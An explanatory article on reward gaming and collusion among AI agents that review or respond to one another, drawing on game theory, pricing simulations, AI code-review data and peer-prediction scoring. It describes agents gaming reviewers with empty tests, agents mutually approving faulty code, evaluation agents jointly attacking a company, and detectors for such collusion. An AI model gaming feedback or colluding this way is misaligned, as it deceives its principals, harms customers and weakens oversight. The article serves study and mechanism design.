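# Reward gaming and collusion among AI agents that give each other feedback

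## What peer feedback is and how agents can exploit it

Peer feedback among AI agents is any response by one agent that changes another agent's reward or later behaviour. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as one that sets prices for a shop or one that uses a language model to write and run code. Feedback helps agents correct mistakes and divide work, but they can also exploit it. An agent can learn to draw favourable responses from its peers without doing the work those responses should reflect, which researchers call reward gaming, reward hacking or specification gaming. Agents collude when they settle into conduct that benefits all of them but harms the people who rely on them.

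### Learning from reward, alone and among other learners

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the process as a loop. At time *t* the agent observes a state *s*ₜ and picks an action *a*ₜ. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward *r*ₜ, which is a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, so an action that lowers its reward now can be worthwhile if it leads to more reward later. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In the standard form, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, a policy gives each available action a probability in every state, and learning shifts those probabilities towards the actions that have brought more reward.

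Developers can train a language model on rewards in this way, adjusting the numbers inside the model. A language-model agent can also change its behaviour without training, because it may read its notes on earlier rounds before it acts again. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change in agents that checked each other's work over ten episodes and gradually stopped asking for the evidence their rules required.

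A single agent usually learns in an environment whose rules don't change. With several agents, the usual model is a stochastic game, in which all the agents' actions together determine each agent's reward and the next state. Agent 1's best policy then depends on agent 2's policy. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that if agent 2 never learns, agent 1 can treat it as part of the environment and use single-agent methods, even if agent 2 acts at random. But if agent 2 does learn, agent 1's best policy keeps changing.

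*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with repeated rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win earns one point, a loss costs one, and agent 1 plays paper 60 per cent of the time and the other two moves 20 per cent each. Scissors then earns agent 2 an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round, while paper earns nothing and rock loses 0.4, so agent 2 learns to play scissors. Once agent 2 always plays scissors, paper always loses and rock always wins, so agent 1 changes its play too, and the two keep adapting to each other. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the common name for this, the moving-target problem, and adds that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies.

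In rock-paper-scissors, one agent can gain only what the other loses, but in many other games both can gain. An agent in those games may do well to consider what its behaviour teaches its peer. Choosing behaviour for its effect on what another agent will learn is called opponent shaping.

### Payments, verdicts and visible reactions

A peer feedback channel is any route by which one agent's response affects another agent's reward or later behaviour. The most direct route is a payment. Imagine two neighbours who share an electric car charger, each with a software agent that books charging times. The agent whose owner leaves early pays the other, out of its own reward, to wait. Both owners may be better off. But the paid agent could also learn to book the busiest hours for a car that needs no charge, so that the other will pay it to give them up. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond,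 Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that methods by which agents pay one another or shape one another's behaviour had so far worked only with fairly simple learners, with no real transfer to language models.

Grades and verdicts on a peer's work are already common in software development. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a programmer who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and a reviewer comments on it before anyone merges the change. AI agents now do both jobs. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2,830,284 pull requests by AI agents in public records from January 2024 to April 2026, of which 248,641 (8.8 per cent) had received at least one AI review. In 208,145 cases the same product wrote and reviewed the change. In the first quarter of 2025, the paper counted 57 pull requests with a review by a different product and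 40 with a review by the same one. By the third quarter the counts were 25,492 and 57,080. These counts are lower bounds because agents do not always leave the marks used to identify them. Such a review is a peer feedback channel if the agent that wrote the change revises it in response, or if a developer later trains that agent on the verdicts.

Agents can also influence each other without payments or messages, just by reacting in ways the other can see. For example, if a shop's pricing program cuts a price and a rival's program matches the cut within the hour, the first program learns that cutting prices wins no customers. Hammond and colleagues describe a harmless case from 2011, in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for 24 million dollars. That price was supracompetitive, meaning higher than ordinary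 competition would produce. It is hard to call this collusion, though, because no buyer would pay that much, so neither seller gained.

### Gaming a reviewer and colluding with one

Reward gaming is possible because designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward a stand-in, or proxy. In a traffic simulation described in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of all cars learned to block motorway on-ramps. This raised the average because traffic on the motorway flowed freely, even though the cars on the ramps stood still.

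*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives no guidance. A peer's verdict is a proxy, so a reviewer with any blind spot leaves room for gaming. The theorem does not establish whether a learning agent will find a way to game the reviewer, or how much damage that would do.

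Suppose a software company runs two agents, A and B. Each writes changes to the company's code, reviews the other's changes, and earns a point whenever the other approves one of its own. The company is the principal, the party whose interests the agents should serve, and it wants code that works.

Agent A might discover that B approves almost any change that comes with a long explanation and a passing test. A then starts attaching tests that check nothing, and its score goes up while the code gets worse. This is reward gaming, and A does it alone. B applies its usual standards, gains nothing and may be the victim. But B is also learning. If it learns to recognise empty tests, A will have to find another way to win its approval, and the two will return to a cycle of adapting to each other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

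In collusion, by contrast, A and B approve all of each other's changes. Each saves the effort of reading the other's code and collects its points. This can hold without any agreement if each agent retaliates for rejections. When A rejects one of B's changes, B rejects A's next one, and A learns that it loses points by reviewing strictly. Collusion without messages or an agreement is called tacit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the same pattern among firms, which can cooperate informally by watching and matching each other's moves.

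However, universal approval does not prove collusion. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that when one family of models both writes and reviews code, the reviewer may overlook the kind of flaw that the writer tends to produce. A and B would then approve each other's faulty code even if neither had anything to gain from the other's approval. Idowu and colleagues describe this as the difficulty of telling coordination from correlation. One could try to tell them apart by replacing B with a reviewer that rejects everything. A should become stricter once it stops getting approvals in return if its leniency was part of an exchange, but it will go on approving the flaws if it cannot see them.

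### When cooperation is unwanted

Most cooperation between agents is welcome. If B tells A that a function fails on empty input, A fixes it and B then approves the change, both agents earn their points and the company gets better code. An observer who saw only the messages and approvals might struggle to tell this from a corrupt exchange. The difference is in whose interests the cooperation harms, so Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as unwanted cooperation. They point out that it can arise between competitors, as when sellers stop undercutting each other at their customers' expense, and between agents that shared goals from the start, if those goals aren't the ones people wanted them to pursue.

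The injured party may be outside the group of agents. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. No agent was worse off, and it is not obvious that any was better off except by the goals OpenAI had set for the test. In their view, the harm to Hugging Face was what mattered. On this approach, somebody outside the system has to decide which actions count as harmful, which can be difficult. Idowu and colleagues argue that the boundary between useful coordination and collusion depends on the context, and that in new applications there may be no record of what honest behaviour looks like. A monitor that is too strict will then punish agents for helping each other.

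### Outcome, joint conduct and intent

People who say that agents have colluded can be making up to three claims: that the outcome was bad for someone outside the group, that the agents brought it about jointly, and that they meant to. In the code-review example, the bad outcome is that faulty code reaches customers with an approval attached. Joint conduct also requires that A's approvals help sustain B's, and vice versa. Intent requires that the agents approve each other's work for the sake of that exchange. The harm to customers is the same in all these cases, but the remedy differs. A more capable reviewer would fix the problem if both agents were missing the same faults, but may not help if the reviewer has a reason to overlook them.

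Researchers define "collusion" differently. *Colosseum* (2026) defines it as coordination by a coalition that steers a system away from its shared objective, and audits for it by measuring regret, the reward forgone compared with the best alternative. Regret measures outcomes, and incompetent agents also incur it, so auditors need a baseline of agents that do not collude. Luo and colleagues count an episode as collusive when both agents accept work that the rules required them to reject, whether or not either acceptance depends on the other.

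Rose and colleagues try to define the joint conduct itself. They require that at least two agents communicate, which can include observing each other's past actions, and that all of them then take the harmful action. Ideally, they would also require that the agents would not have acted as they did without the communication. Researchers cannot always rerun events to check this, so Rose and colleagues settle for a correlation between the communication and the harm. This weaker test is practical, but it could include two reviewers who exchanged harmless messages and then independently made the same mistake.

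Intent is the hardest of the three to establish, and many researchers leave it out. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, formally defines collusion without requiring a secret agreement or an intention. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does require secrecy and describes the collaboration as one that "aims to subvert" the system's goals. That description is hard to reconcile with its acceptance that AI systems may behave collusively without explicit malicious intent. An agent's written reasoning can provide some evidence of its purpose, but a private note in which A decides to relax its standards does not establish that A and B had a plan.

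### What different kinds of study can establish

A theorem can establish which conduct benefits agents under stated assumptions, but not whether real agents satisfy those assumptions or ever learn that conduct. Simulations with reinforcement learners can show whether agents learn it, and researchers can rerun them with a communication channel removed, which is the most direct way to test for joint conduct. But these simulations are simple, and Hammond and colleagues judged in 2025 that research on AI collusion had been mostly speculative or confined to simple settings. Experiments with language models use the kind of system that companies deploy. They can demonstrate that a given model behaves in a certain way under given instructions, but another prompt or task may change the result, and agents that collude because a researcher told them to are poor evidence of what agents do unprompted.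 Field observation has real stakes and large numbers but seldom a controlled comparison. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the median first review arrived after 4.7 minutes when the same product wrote and reviewed the code and after 1.2 minutes when the products differed. One would expect the opposite if products approved their own work with little scrutiny. They attribute the gap largely to which reviewers appear in each group, and they could not tell whether a human had also reviewed the code or whether the code contained defects. Tests of monitors measure how well a detector separates cases already labelled as collusive from innocent ones, so their results are only as informative as the labels. Rose and colleagues trained detectors on agents that had instructions to collude, and found that the detectors transferred only partly to agents that had begun to collude without being told.

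## Theory of repeated games: when collusion pays and whether learners reach it

Colluding often means giving up a short-term gain. For example, a seller that keeps its price high passes up sales it could win by undercutting its rival. Game theory can explain why the seller might do this if it expects to meet the same rival again. Whether agents that learn by trial and error will learn to collude is a separate question, and most of the theorems about it are recent.

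### The game and where feedback enters it

In the simplest stochastic games every agent sees the full state. Agents in practice seldom do, so theorists of collusion often use a partially observable stochastic game, which has the following components:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to *n*;
- a set of states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the agents' actions;
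- a set of actions for each agent;
- a set of observations for each agent, which cover only what that agent can see;
- a reward function for each agent;
- a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each round the agent has to wait.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) models a bluffing card game in this form. The state includes every player's hand, but each player observes only its own hand, the other players' public claims, and the cards that challenges have revealed.

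Because an agent cannot see the full state, its policy depends on its history of observations and actions. Together the agents' policies form a joint policy π, and the value of π to agent *i* is its expected discounted return:

*U*ᵢ(π) = expected value of (*r*₀ + δ*r*₁ + δ²*r*₂ + …)

With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives in two rounds counts as 8.1 now.

Peer feedback can enter this model through an agent's observations, such as messages, written verdicts, or a rival pricing program matching a price cut. It can also enter through the reward. In the code-review example, part of agent A's reward depends on whether B approves its work. Similarly, if B pays A an amount *m*, A's reward rises by *m* and B's falls by *m*. If a company hid the reviewers' names, A could not retaliate against B in particular, but B's approvals would still raise A's reward.

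### Defining collusion by its payoffs

The definition of collusion by Foxabbott and colleagues fits this model. It requires that the colluders benefit at someone else's expense, but not that they act secretly or intentionally. According to Rose and colleagues, the definition leaves out secrecy because the harm is the same with or without it, and intent because Foxabbott and colleagues did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

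The definition compares a joint policy π′ with a baseline π for a group of at least two colluders and a separate group of at least one victim. π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if every colluder has a higher expected return under π′ than under π and every victim has a lower one. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, π and π′ are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

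The definition of weak collusion is easy to satisfy. Suppose four agents play cards and two of them separately become better players. Their returns go up and the other two players' returns go down, so the new joint policy is weakly collusive relative to the old one, even though neither improved player did anything to help the other. The equilibrium requirement narrows the definition but is hard to check. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* tests only for weak collusion because language models need not play equilibrium strategies. Its baseline is the same game without the offer of a secret tool, which makes it less likely that a difference in skill explains the result.

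Rose and colleagues raise three other objections to the definition. It assumes that each agent has a known utility, but they doubt that language models have coherent ones. It classes each agent as a colluder or a victim for the whole game, although an agent could help to exploit a peer in one round and be exploited in the next. It also requires the victims to be agents in the game, which leaves out customers and bystanders. One could add the customers as a player with a reward but no actions. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) similarly gives a third party a welfare level that depends on the agents' actions. Under its definition, agents collude when they sustain payoffs above those of the one-shot Nash equilibrium while the third party's discounted welfare falls below its level in that equilibrium.

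Foxabbott and colleagues also discuss ways to intervene on a game to reduce collusion, and report theoretical and experimental results supporting three of them. The workshop listing puts their paper under mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested agents behave as the designer wants. A designer could, for instance, change what the agents observe or what earns them a reward. Working out when agents gain from colluding helps show which changes might matter.

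### When a threat of punishment works

In a simple example, two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every round. Each earns 10 if both choose the high price and 5 if both choose the low price. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, the low price is better whatever the rival does, since 15 beats 10 and 5 beats 0. Both sellers therefore charge the low price in the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and 5 is the competitive payoff.

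Now suppose the sellers meet again and again, and each follows a strategy called grim trigger. A seller charges the high price as long as both did so in the previous round. After any other outcome it charges the low price, and because that outcome then repeats itself, it does so for good. A seller who goes along with this earns 10 in every round, which is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

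A seller who undercuts earns 15 once and 5 in every later round, which is worth

15 + 5δ / (1 − δ).

Undercutting does not pay if 10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 5δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 10δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. With *D* for the payoff from deviating, *C* for the collusive payoff and *N* for the competitive payoff, the same steps give the general condition:

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

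The numerator is what a seller gains by undercutting, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops once the punishment starts. At a discount factor of 0.5, colluding and undercutting are both worth 20. At 0.8, colluding is worth 50 and undercutting 35. At 0.3, colluding is worth about 14.3 and undercutting about 17.1, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter undercutting. Sellers have to be more patient to keep colluding when undercutting pays more. If it paid 25 instead of 15, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.75.

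A threat also works only if the seller would be willing to carry it out. Under grim trigger it would be, because once the rival charges the low price, the seller's best reply is to charge it too. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning each seller's strategy is the best it can do at every point the game could reach, including after someone has cheated. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove this for any number of sellers under the same condition on the discount factor.

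The calculation assumes that the sellers do not know which round will be their last. If they did, both would charge the low price in that round, because neither could be punished afterwards. Since the last round's price would be low whatever happened earlier, cheating in the round before would also go unpunished, and so on back to the first round. The calculation also assumes that each seller sees at once what the other has done. If the victim noticed only after two rounds of undercutting, the cheat would earn 15 twice, and the discount factor would have to be at least √0.5, or about 0.71, for collusion to pay. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) treats the general problem, in which players get imperfect signals of each other's behaviour, and derives a bound on the strength of their incentives from the discount factor, the precision of the signals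 and the variance of the payoffs.

### What the folk theorem adds

Grim trigger shows that one collusive outcome can be an equilibrium, and the folk theorem, a family of results on repeated games, extends this to a great many outcomes if the players are patient enough. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), the theorem implies that any pair of prices that gives each of two sellers at least its competitive profit can occur in an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the example above, the sellers could charge the high price in every round, in every other round, or never.

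The strategies behind the theorem can be complicated. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) points out that in some games the punishers have to randomise between actions. They will do so only if every action in the mix is equally good for them, which requires later compensation that depends on the exact discount factor. A simple learner is unlikely to find such a strategy. But grim trigger can sustain many collusive outcomes, and it requires a memory of only one round.

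The folk theorem does not predict which equilibrium players will reach, and competitive pricing in every round is always one of the possibilities. It also does not show that players who start out of equilibrium will reach one. Sellers rarely know their rivals' costs or the demand for their goods, so they cannot simply compute an equilibrium and play it. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, note that there is no comprehensive theory of which learning algorithms converge to a Nash equilibrium in which games. In some games, no learning rule reliably leads to a Nash equilibrium if each player adjusts without knowing the others' rewards. In others, the players may cycle or behave chaotically. Learning that undercutting will be punished is especially hard, because a seller has to undercut, see its profits fall in later rounds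 and connect the two, while its rival may be changing its own policy.

### Learners that settle on high prices

Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studied sellers that are actor-critic learners. Each seller has a policy (the "actor") and an estimate of the long-run reward from different choices (the "critic"), and it gradually shifts its policy towards the choices with the highest estimates. The sellers choose quantities instead of prices. The market price falls as their total output rises, so collusion means producing less.

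Possnig proved that in the long run these learners behave like a noisy version of a differential equation if their learning steps shrink at a suitable rate and the critic's errors stay small and well-behaved. An equilibrium is stable if the equation carries nearby policies back to it, and unstable if it can carry them away. Learners settle on each stable equilibrium with positive probability and do not settle on unstable ones.

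Which equilibria are stable depends on what the sellers observe. If they see only the last round's price, they can learn the competitive equilibrium under a condition on payoffs that common textbook versions of the model satisfy. Possnig also constructed a signal with two possible values that makes the competitive equilibrium unstable for certain payoffs. The sellers then never converge to it, and they have a positive probability of converging to a collusive equilibrium, in which they produce little under one value of the signal and punish each other with high output under the other. In a numerical example, sellers that started close to the competitive equilibrium ended up near the collusive one.

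The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the theorem shows that changing only what agents observe can be enough to make collusion learnable. But Possnig designed the signal for this purpose, and the theorem does not establish that the signals available in real markets have the same effect. The "positive probability" could also be small.

Chica and colleagues analyse Q-learning, a simpler method that most simulations of pricing agents use. Each seller has a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge after every combination of last-round prices. When it charges a price and earns a profit, it updates that one entry:

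new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. During a trial period the sellers pick prices at random, favoring those with higher values. After a deadline they always pick the price with the highest value.

The paper's first theorem gives two conditions under which every seller charges a given high price for ever after the deadline. First, that price must have the highest value in each seller's table, both after the prices charged in the final trial round and after a round in which everyone charged the high price. Second, after a round in which everyone charged the high price, no other price can have a value greater than that of earning the collusive profit for ever. Neither condition requires undercutting to actually be unprofitable.

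In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.5, charging the high price forever is worth 20. If the rival would keep charging the high price regardless, undercutting in every round would earn 15 a round, for a discounted total of 30. But a seller that has never undercut may still have the low price in its table at the starting value of zero. Because the seller always picks the entry with the highest value, it never tries the low price and never corrects the zero.

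Chica and colleagues then show that sellers whose tables start with all zeros get locked in like this with positive probability. The proof uses one sequence, in which every seller happens to draw the high price in every trial round, to get a lower bound on that probability. For two sellers, the bound is at most 1 in 16 with two available prices and at most 1 in 50,625 with fifteen. Other sequences can also lead to high prices, so the true probability may be much larger, and Chica and colleagues say that their bound does not estimate how often lock-in occurs. The same argument works for the competitive price if it yields any profit, so chance in the trial period can decide which of the two prices sellers lock into.

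A similar result holds for tables that start with random values, where high prices can win because they happened to begin with the highest entries. The proof requires the learning rates over the whole trial period to sum to less than a quarter, so the sellers learn very little before they stop experimenting. Both results depend on how poorly the sellers have explored.

### Learners that return to competitive prices

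Other learning methods lead away from collusion. Many of them guarantee a limit on regret, which here means how much more a seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rivals actually charged. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Some no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, meaning they almost never choose an action whose average past reward is clearly lower than another's. In the two-price example, the low price would have earned more than the high price against any sequence of rival prices, so two mean-based learners that compare the prices this way will end up charging the low one. This comparison ignores how the rival might have reacted to a price cut, so the threat of punishment doesn't keep their prices high. Bichler and colleagues prove that mean-based learners converge to the competitive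 price, or to one next to it, in several standard models of price competition with identical sellers.

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, extend this to a wider class of learners. An action is dominated if some other action earns more whatever the other players do. Crossing out the dominated actions may leave others dominated in the smaller game, and these can be crossed out in turn. Learners in this class almost never play an action that this procedure removes, which rules out collusion in the market models the paper considers. Nisan and Zerah also prove that a no-regret guarantee alone isn't enough to rule out collusion. Two sellers with many prices to choose from could vary their prices in step so that neither would have earned more by charging any single fixed price.

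### Whether collusion needs threats

The economist Joseph Harrington defined collusion in 2018 as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who ran the best-known simulations of pricing agents, took the same view because such strategies make high prices an equilibrium. High prices without such strategies, they argued, result from "a failure to optimize". A firm in that position could profit by cutting its price and would presumably discover this sooner or later.

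The lock-in that Chica and colleagues describe fits this distinction. When the sellers start with tables of zeros and charge only the high price in the trial period, they learn nothing about how to respond to a price cut. If one of them were forced to cut its price, the others would find only zeros for the new situation and choose at random. Chica and colleagues also describe "naive collusion", in which sellers charge the high price whatever happened in the last round. This is not an equilibrium unless the high price is already one in the one-round game, because a seller could undercut the others without being punished. Calvano and colleagues call such cases spurious, as opposed to genuine, collusion. These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* that Q-learners who converge to a collusive outcome have implicitly learned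 a punishment for each player who deviates, since naive sellers also profit at the buyers' expense but have learned no punishment.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that high prices can also arise without the threats or mistakes described so far. In their main model, two sellers with no production costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. Competition should push the price close to zero. One seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, then looks for a profitable policy against it. This policy may choose each price with a fixed probability, so it never responds to the learner and cannot contain a threat.

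This can raise prices. Suppose, for example, that the optimiser draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 0.5. A no-regret learner will therefore come to charge about 0.5. It then earns an average of 0.25 a round, and the optimiser, which makes the sale whenever its own price is below 0.5, earns 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average for something that costs nothing to make. The optimiser can earn more by choosing a better price distribution.

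Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learner uses any no-regret algorithm, and the optimiser earns at least what random pricing would bring, both sellers receive a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue. The fractions in their proofs are small, but they give numerical evidence that prices reach at least 2/e, or about 74 per cent, of the monopoly price. They also show that near-monopoly prices can arise without explicit threats in a Nash equilibrium, where neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm. This can happen when the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, meaning it could not have earned more by substituting a different price every time it charged a particular one, and the optimiser chooses its prices at random with suitable fixed probabilities.

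At least in this model, it seems that high prices can last without threats or mistakes. Once the learner has settled on 0.5, the optimiser could make every sale by charging 0.49 in every round, but if it kept doing so, the learner would find out and undercut it. The prospect of that reaction keeps the optimiser's prices spread out, much as the prospect of a price war would. (An optimiser that allows for this reaction is doing opponent shaping.) But the learner is only following its own profits, and the optimiser's odds are fixed, so nothing punishes the learner. If this counts as a scheme of reward and punishment, so does ordinary competition, where a shop lowers its price because its rival has.

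Under Harrington's definition, the two sellers are not colluding, only charging a lot. The advantage of this definition is that it identifies a particular kind of conduct that a regulator could look for and forbid. But Bichler and colleagues quote the argument of Ibrahim Abada and co-authors that consumers are harmed by high prices, not by the policies that produce them. Bichler and colleagues themselves count any persistent supracompetitive outcome as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produce it without having been designed to. A theorem can't settle whether "collusion" should refer to joint conduct, as in Harrington's definition, or to the outcome, as in theirs.

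The theorems matter for what a regulator or designer should do. If punishment sustains high prices, it may help to make price cuts harder for rivals to detect, since this raises the patience that collusion requires. This would do little about sellers who have never discovered that undercutting is profitable. Those sellers need to experiment more, or to update their estimates for prices they did not charge. Chica and colleagues cite simulations by John Asker and co-authors in which algorithms that updated their estimates this way priced competitively. A ban on threats would not stop the learner and the optimiser from keeping prices high. Other researchers have proposed requiring pricing algorithms to have no swap regret. Prices become competitive on average if both sellers meet that standard, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that it is not enough for only one to meet it.

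## Theory of peer scoring: why rewarding agreement invites empty agreement

If two reviewers are rewarded for agreeing and both approve everything, they always agree, and neither can gain by reading the work more carefully. They have no incentive to deviate, unlike sellers, who could gain by undercutting each other. Peer prediction is the study of how to reward reviewers for honest reports when nobody can check them against the truth. Researchers first applied it to people who rate products or grade essays, and later to language models.

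### Paying for agreement

Suppose 80 per cent of the items under review are good. Two reviewers each judge an item correctly 90 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and each earns 1 when their reports match. Honest reports match when both reviewers are right or both are wrong, which has probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If both reviewers always say "good", they match every time and earn 1 per item. They also save the effort of looking.

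Honesty is still an equilibrium here. A reviewer who judges an item to be bad can expect the other to agree with probability 0.65, so it does better to report "bad". But if 95 per cent of the items were good, the other reviewer would call the same item good with probability 0.64, and an honest "bad" would usually lose the reward. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe this problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, and so won't report the bad experience if the reward is for agreeing.

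Miller and colleagues proposed scoring predictions instead of matches. Each rater only reports its experience. A central system uses that report to estimate how likely another rater is to report a good or a bad experience. The system then pays the first rater according to the probability it gave to the other rater's actual report, for example by paying the logarithm of that probability.

In their example, half of all products are of high quality. A high-quality product gives a good experience 85 per cent of the time and a low-quality one 45 per cent of the time. After a bad experience, the chance that another rater had a good one is 0.54, and after a good experience it is 0.71. A rater who honestly reports a bad experience therefore scores, on average,

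0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69.

If it claims a good experience instead, the system predicts 0.71 and the average score falls to

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75.

Honesty is the better choice even though the other rater will probably report a good experience. (The system can add a constant to make the payments positive.)

This calculation assumes that the other rater is honest. If both raters always claim a good experience, each scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, on every product, while honest raters average about −0.63. Neither can gain by changing its own reports, so this is also an equilibrium, called uninformative because the reports don't depend on the products. According to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016), peer prediction always has such equilibria. If nobody else's report depends on the item, a reviewer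 can't match the others better by looking at it.

### Subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway

Uninformative equilibria may be harmless if honest reporting earns a higher score. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a scoring rule with this property for reviews with two possible verdicts. A reviewer gains a point if its report matches another reviewer's report on the same item, and loses a point if its report on a second item matches the other reviewer's report on a third.

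In the first example, an honest reviewer says "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Honest reports on different items therefore match with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.615, and honest reviewers score 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205 on average. Reviewers who always say "good" match on every pair of reports, whether the items are the same or different, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. If careful reviewing takes effort, the designer can scale up the payments until the 0.205 advantage outweighs that effort.

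Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) had suggested a different remedy, giving high scores to answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that its guarantee requires very many reports on each item, which would be impractical for most reviewing.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, generalised the subtraction to any number of grades. Let *k* be an item that both reviewers graded, and let *l* and *m* be two other items. The payment for item *k* is

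*S*(reviewer 1 on *k*, reviewer 2 on *k*) − *S*(reviewer 1 on *l*, reviewer 2 on *m*),

where *S* is a table of points for each pair of grades. The expected payment for honest reviewers is the sum of *S*(*i*, *j*) × Δ(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of grades, with

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(grades *i* and *j* on the same item) − P(*i*) × P(*j*).

In the example, Δ is about 0.102 for each of the two matching pairs and −0.102 for each of the two mismatched pairs. Every row and column of Δ adds up to zero, so a reviewer who ignores the items scores zero on average, whatever the other reviewer does.

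With more than two grades, reviewers who earn points only for exact matches can score higher by lying. A reviewer who gives an essay one out of five can expect a one or a two from the other reviewer, so both can earn more points by agreeing to report every two as a one. Shnayder and colleagues found this pattern in 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given each other. Exact matching avoided the problem for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five. Their rule, correlated agreement, gives a point for any pair of grades with a positive Δ, so a one and a two also count as agreement.

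These results rest on several assumptions:

- The items are alike before anyone reviews them, and reviewers don't know which items will earn the bonus and which the deduction.
- Reviewers care only about the payment. The agents in the code-review example would break this assumption if each also wanted the other to approve its work.
- The designer knows which pairs of grades are positively correlated, or has enough reports to estimate this.
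- A reviewer's report can depend on its judgement of the item's quality, but not on any other feature of the item.

Miller and colleagues' rule guarantees only that honesty is an equilibrium. Under the assumptions above, correlated agreement also guarantees that no pair of strategies scores higher than honesty, and that ignoring the items scores strictly lower. Shnayder and colleagues call this informed truthfulness. Some dishonest strategies can still tie with honesty. For instance, if "ape" and "monkey" are correlated with the same labels, a reviewer loses nothing by calling every ape a monkey. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for two verdicts is strongly truthful, meaning that every other pair of strategies scores strictly lower than honesty, unless both reviewers call good items bad and bad items good.

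### Shared mistakes and irrelevant features

The table applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to reviewers who break the assumption that mistakes are independent or the assumption that only quality matters. As before, 80 per cent of the items are good.

| Reviewers | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
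| Always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Identical copies, right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| Identical copies, right 60% of the time | 1 | 0.507 | 0.493 |
| Both report an irrelevant feature that half the items have | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two copies of one model that make all the same mistakes score nearly twice as high as independent reviewers of equal accuracy. Less accurate copies score even higher, because their verdicts split more evenly between "good" and "bad" and so match less often on different items. Real copies might share only some of their mistakes. If they shared half, they would match on 90 per cent of items and score 0.285.

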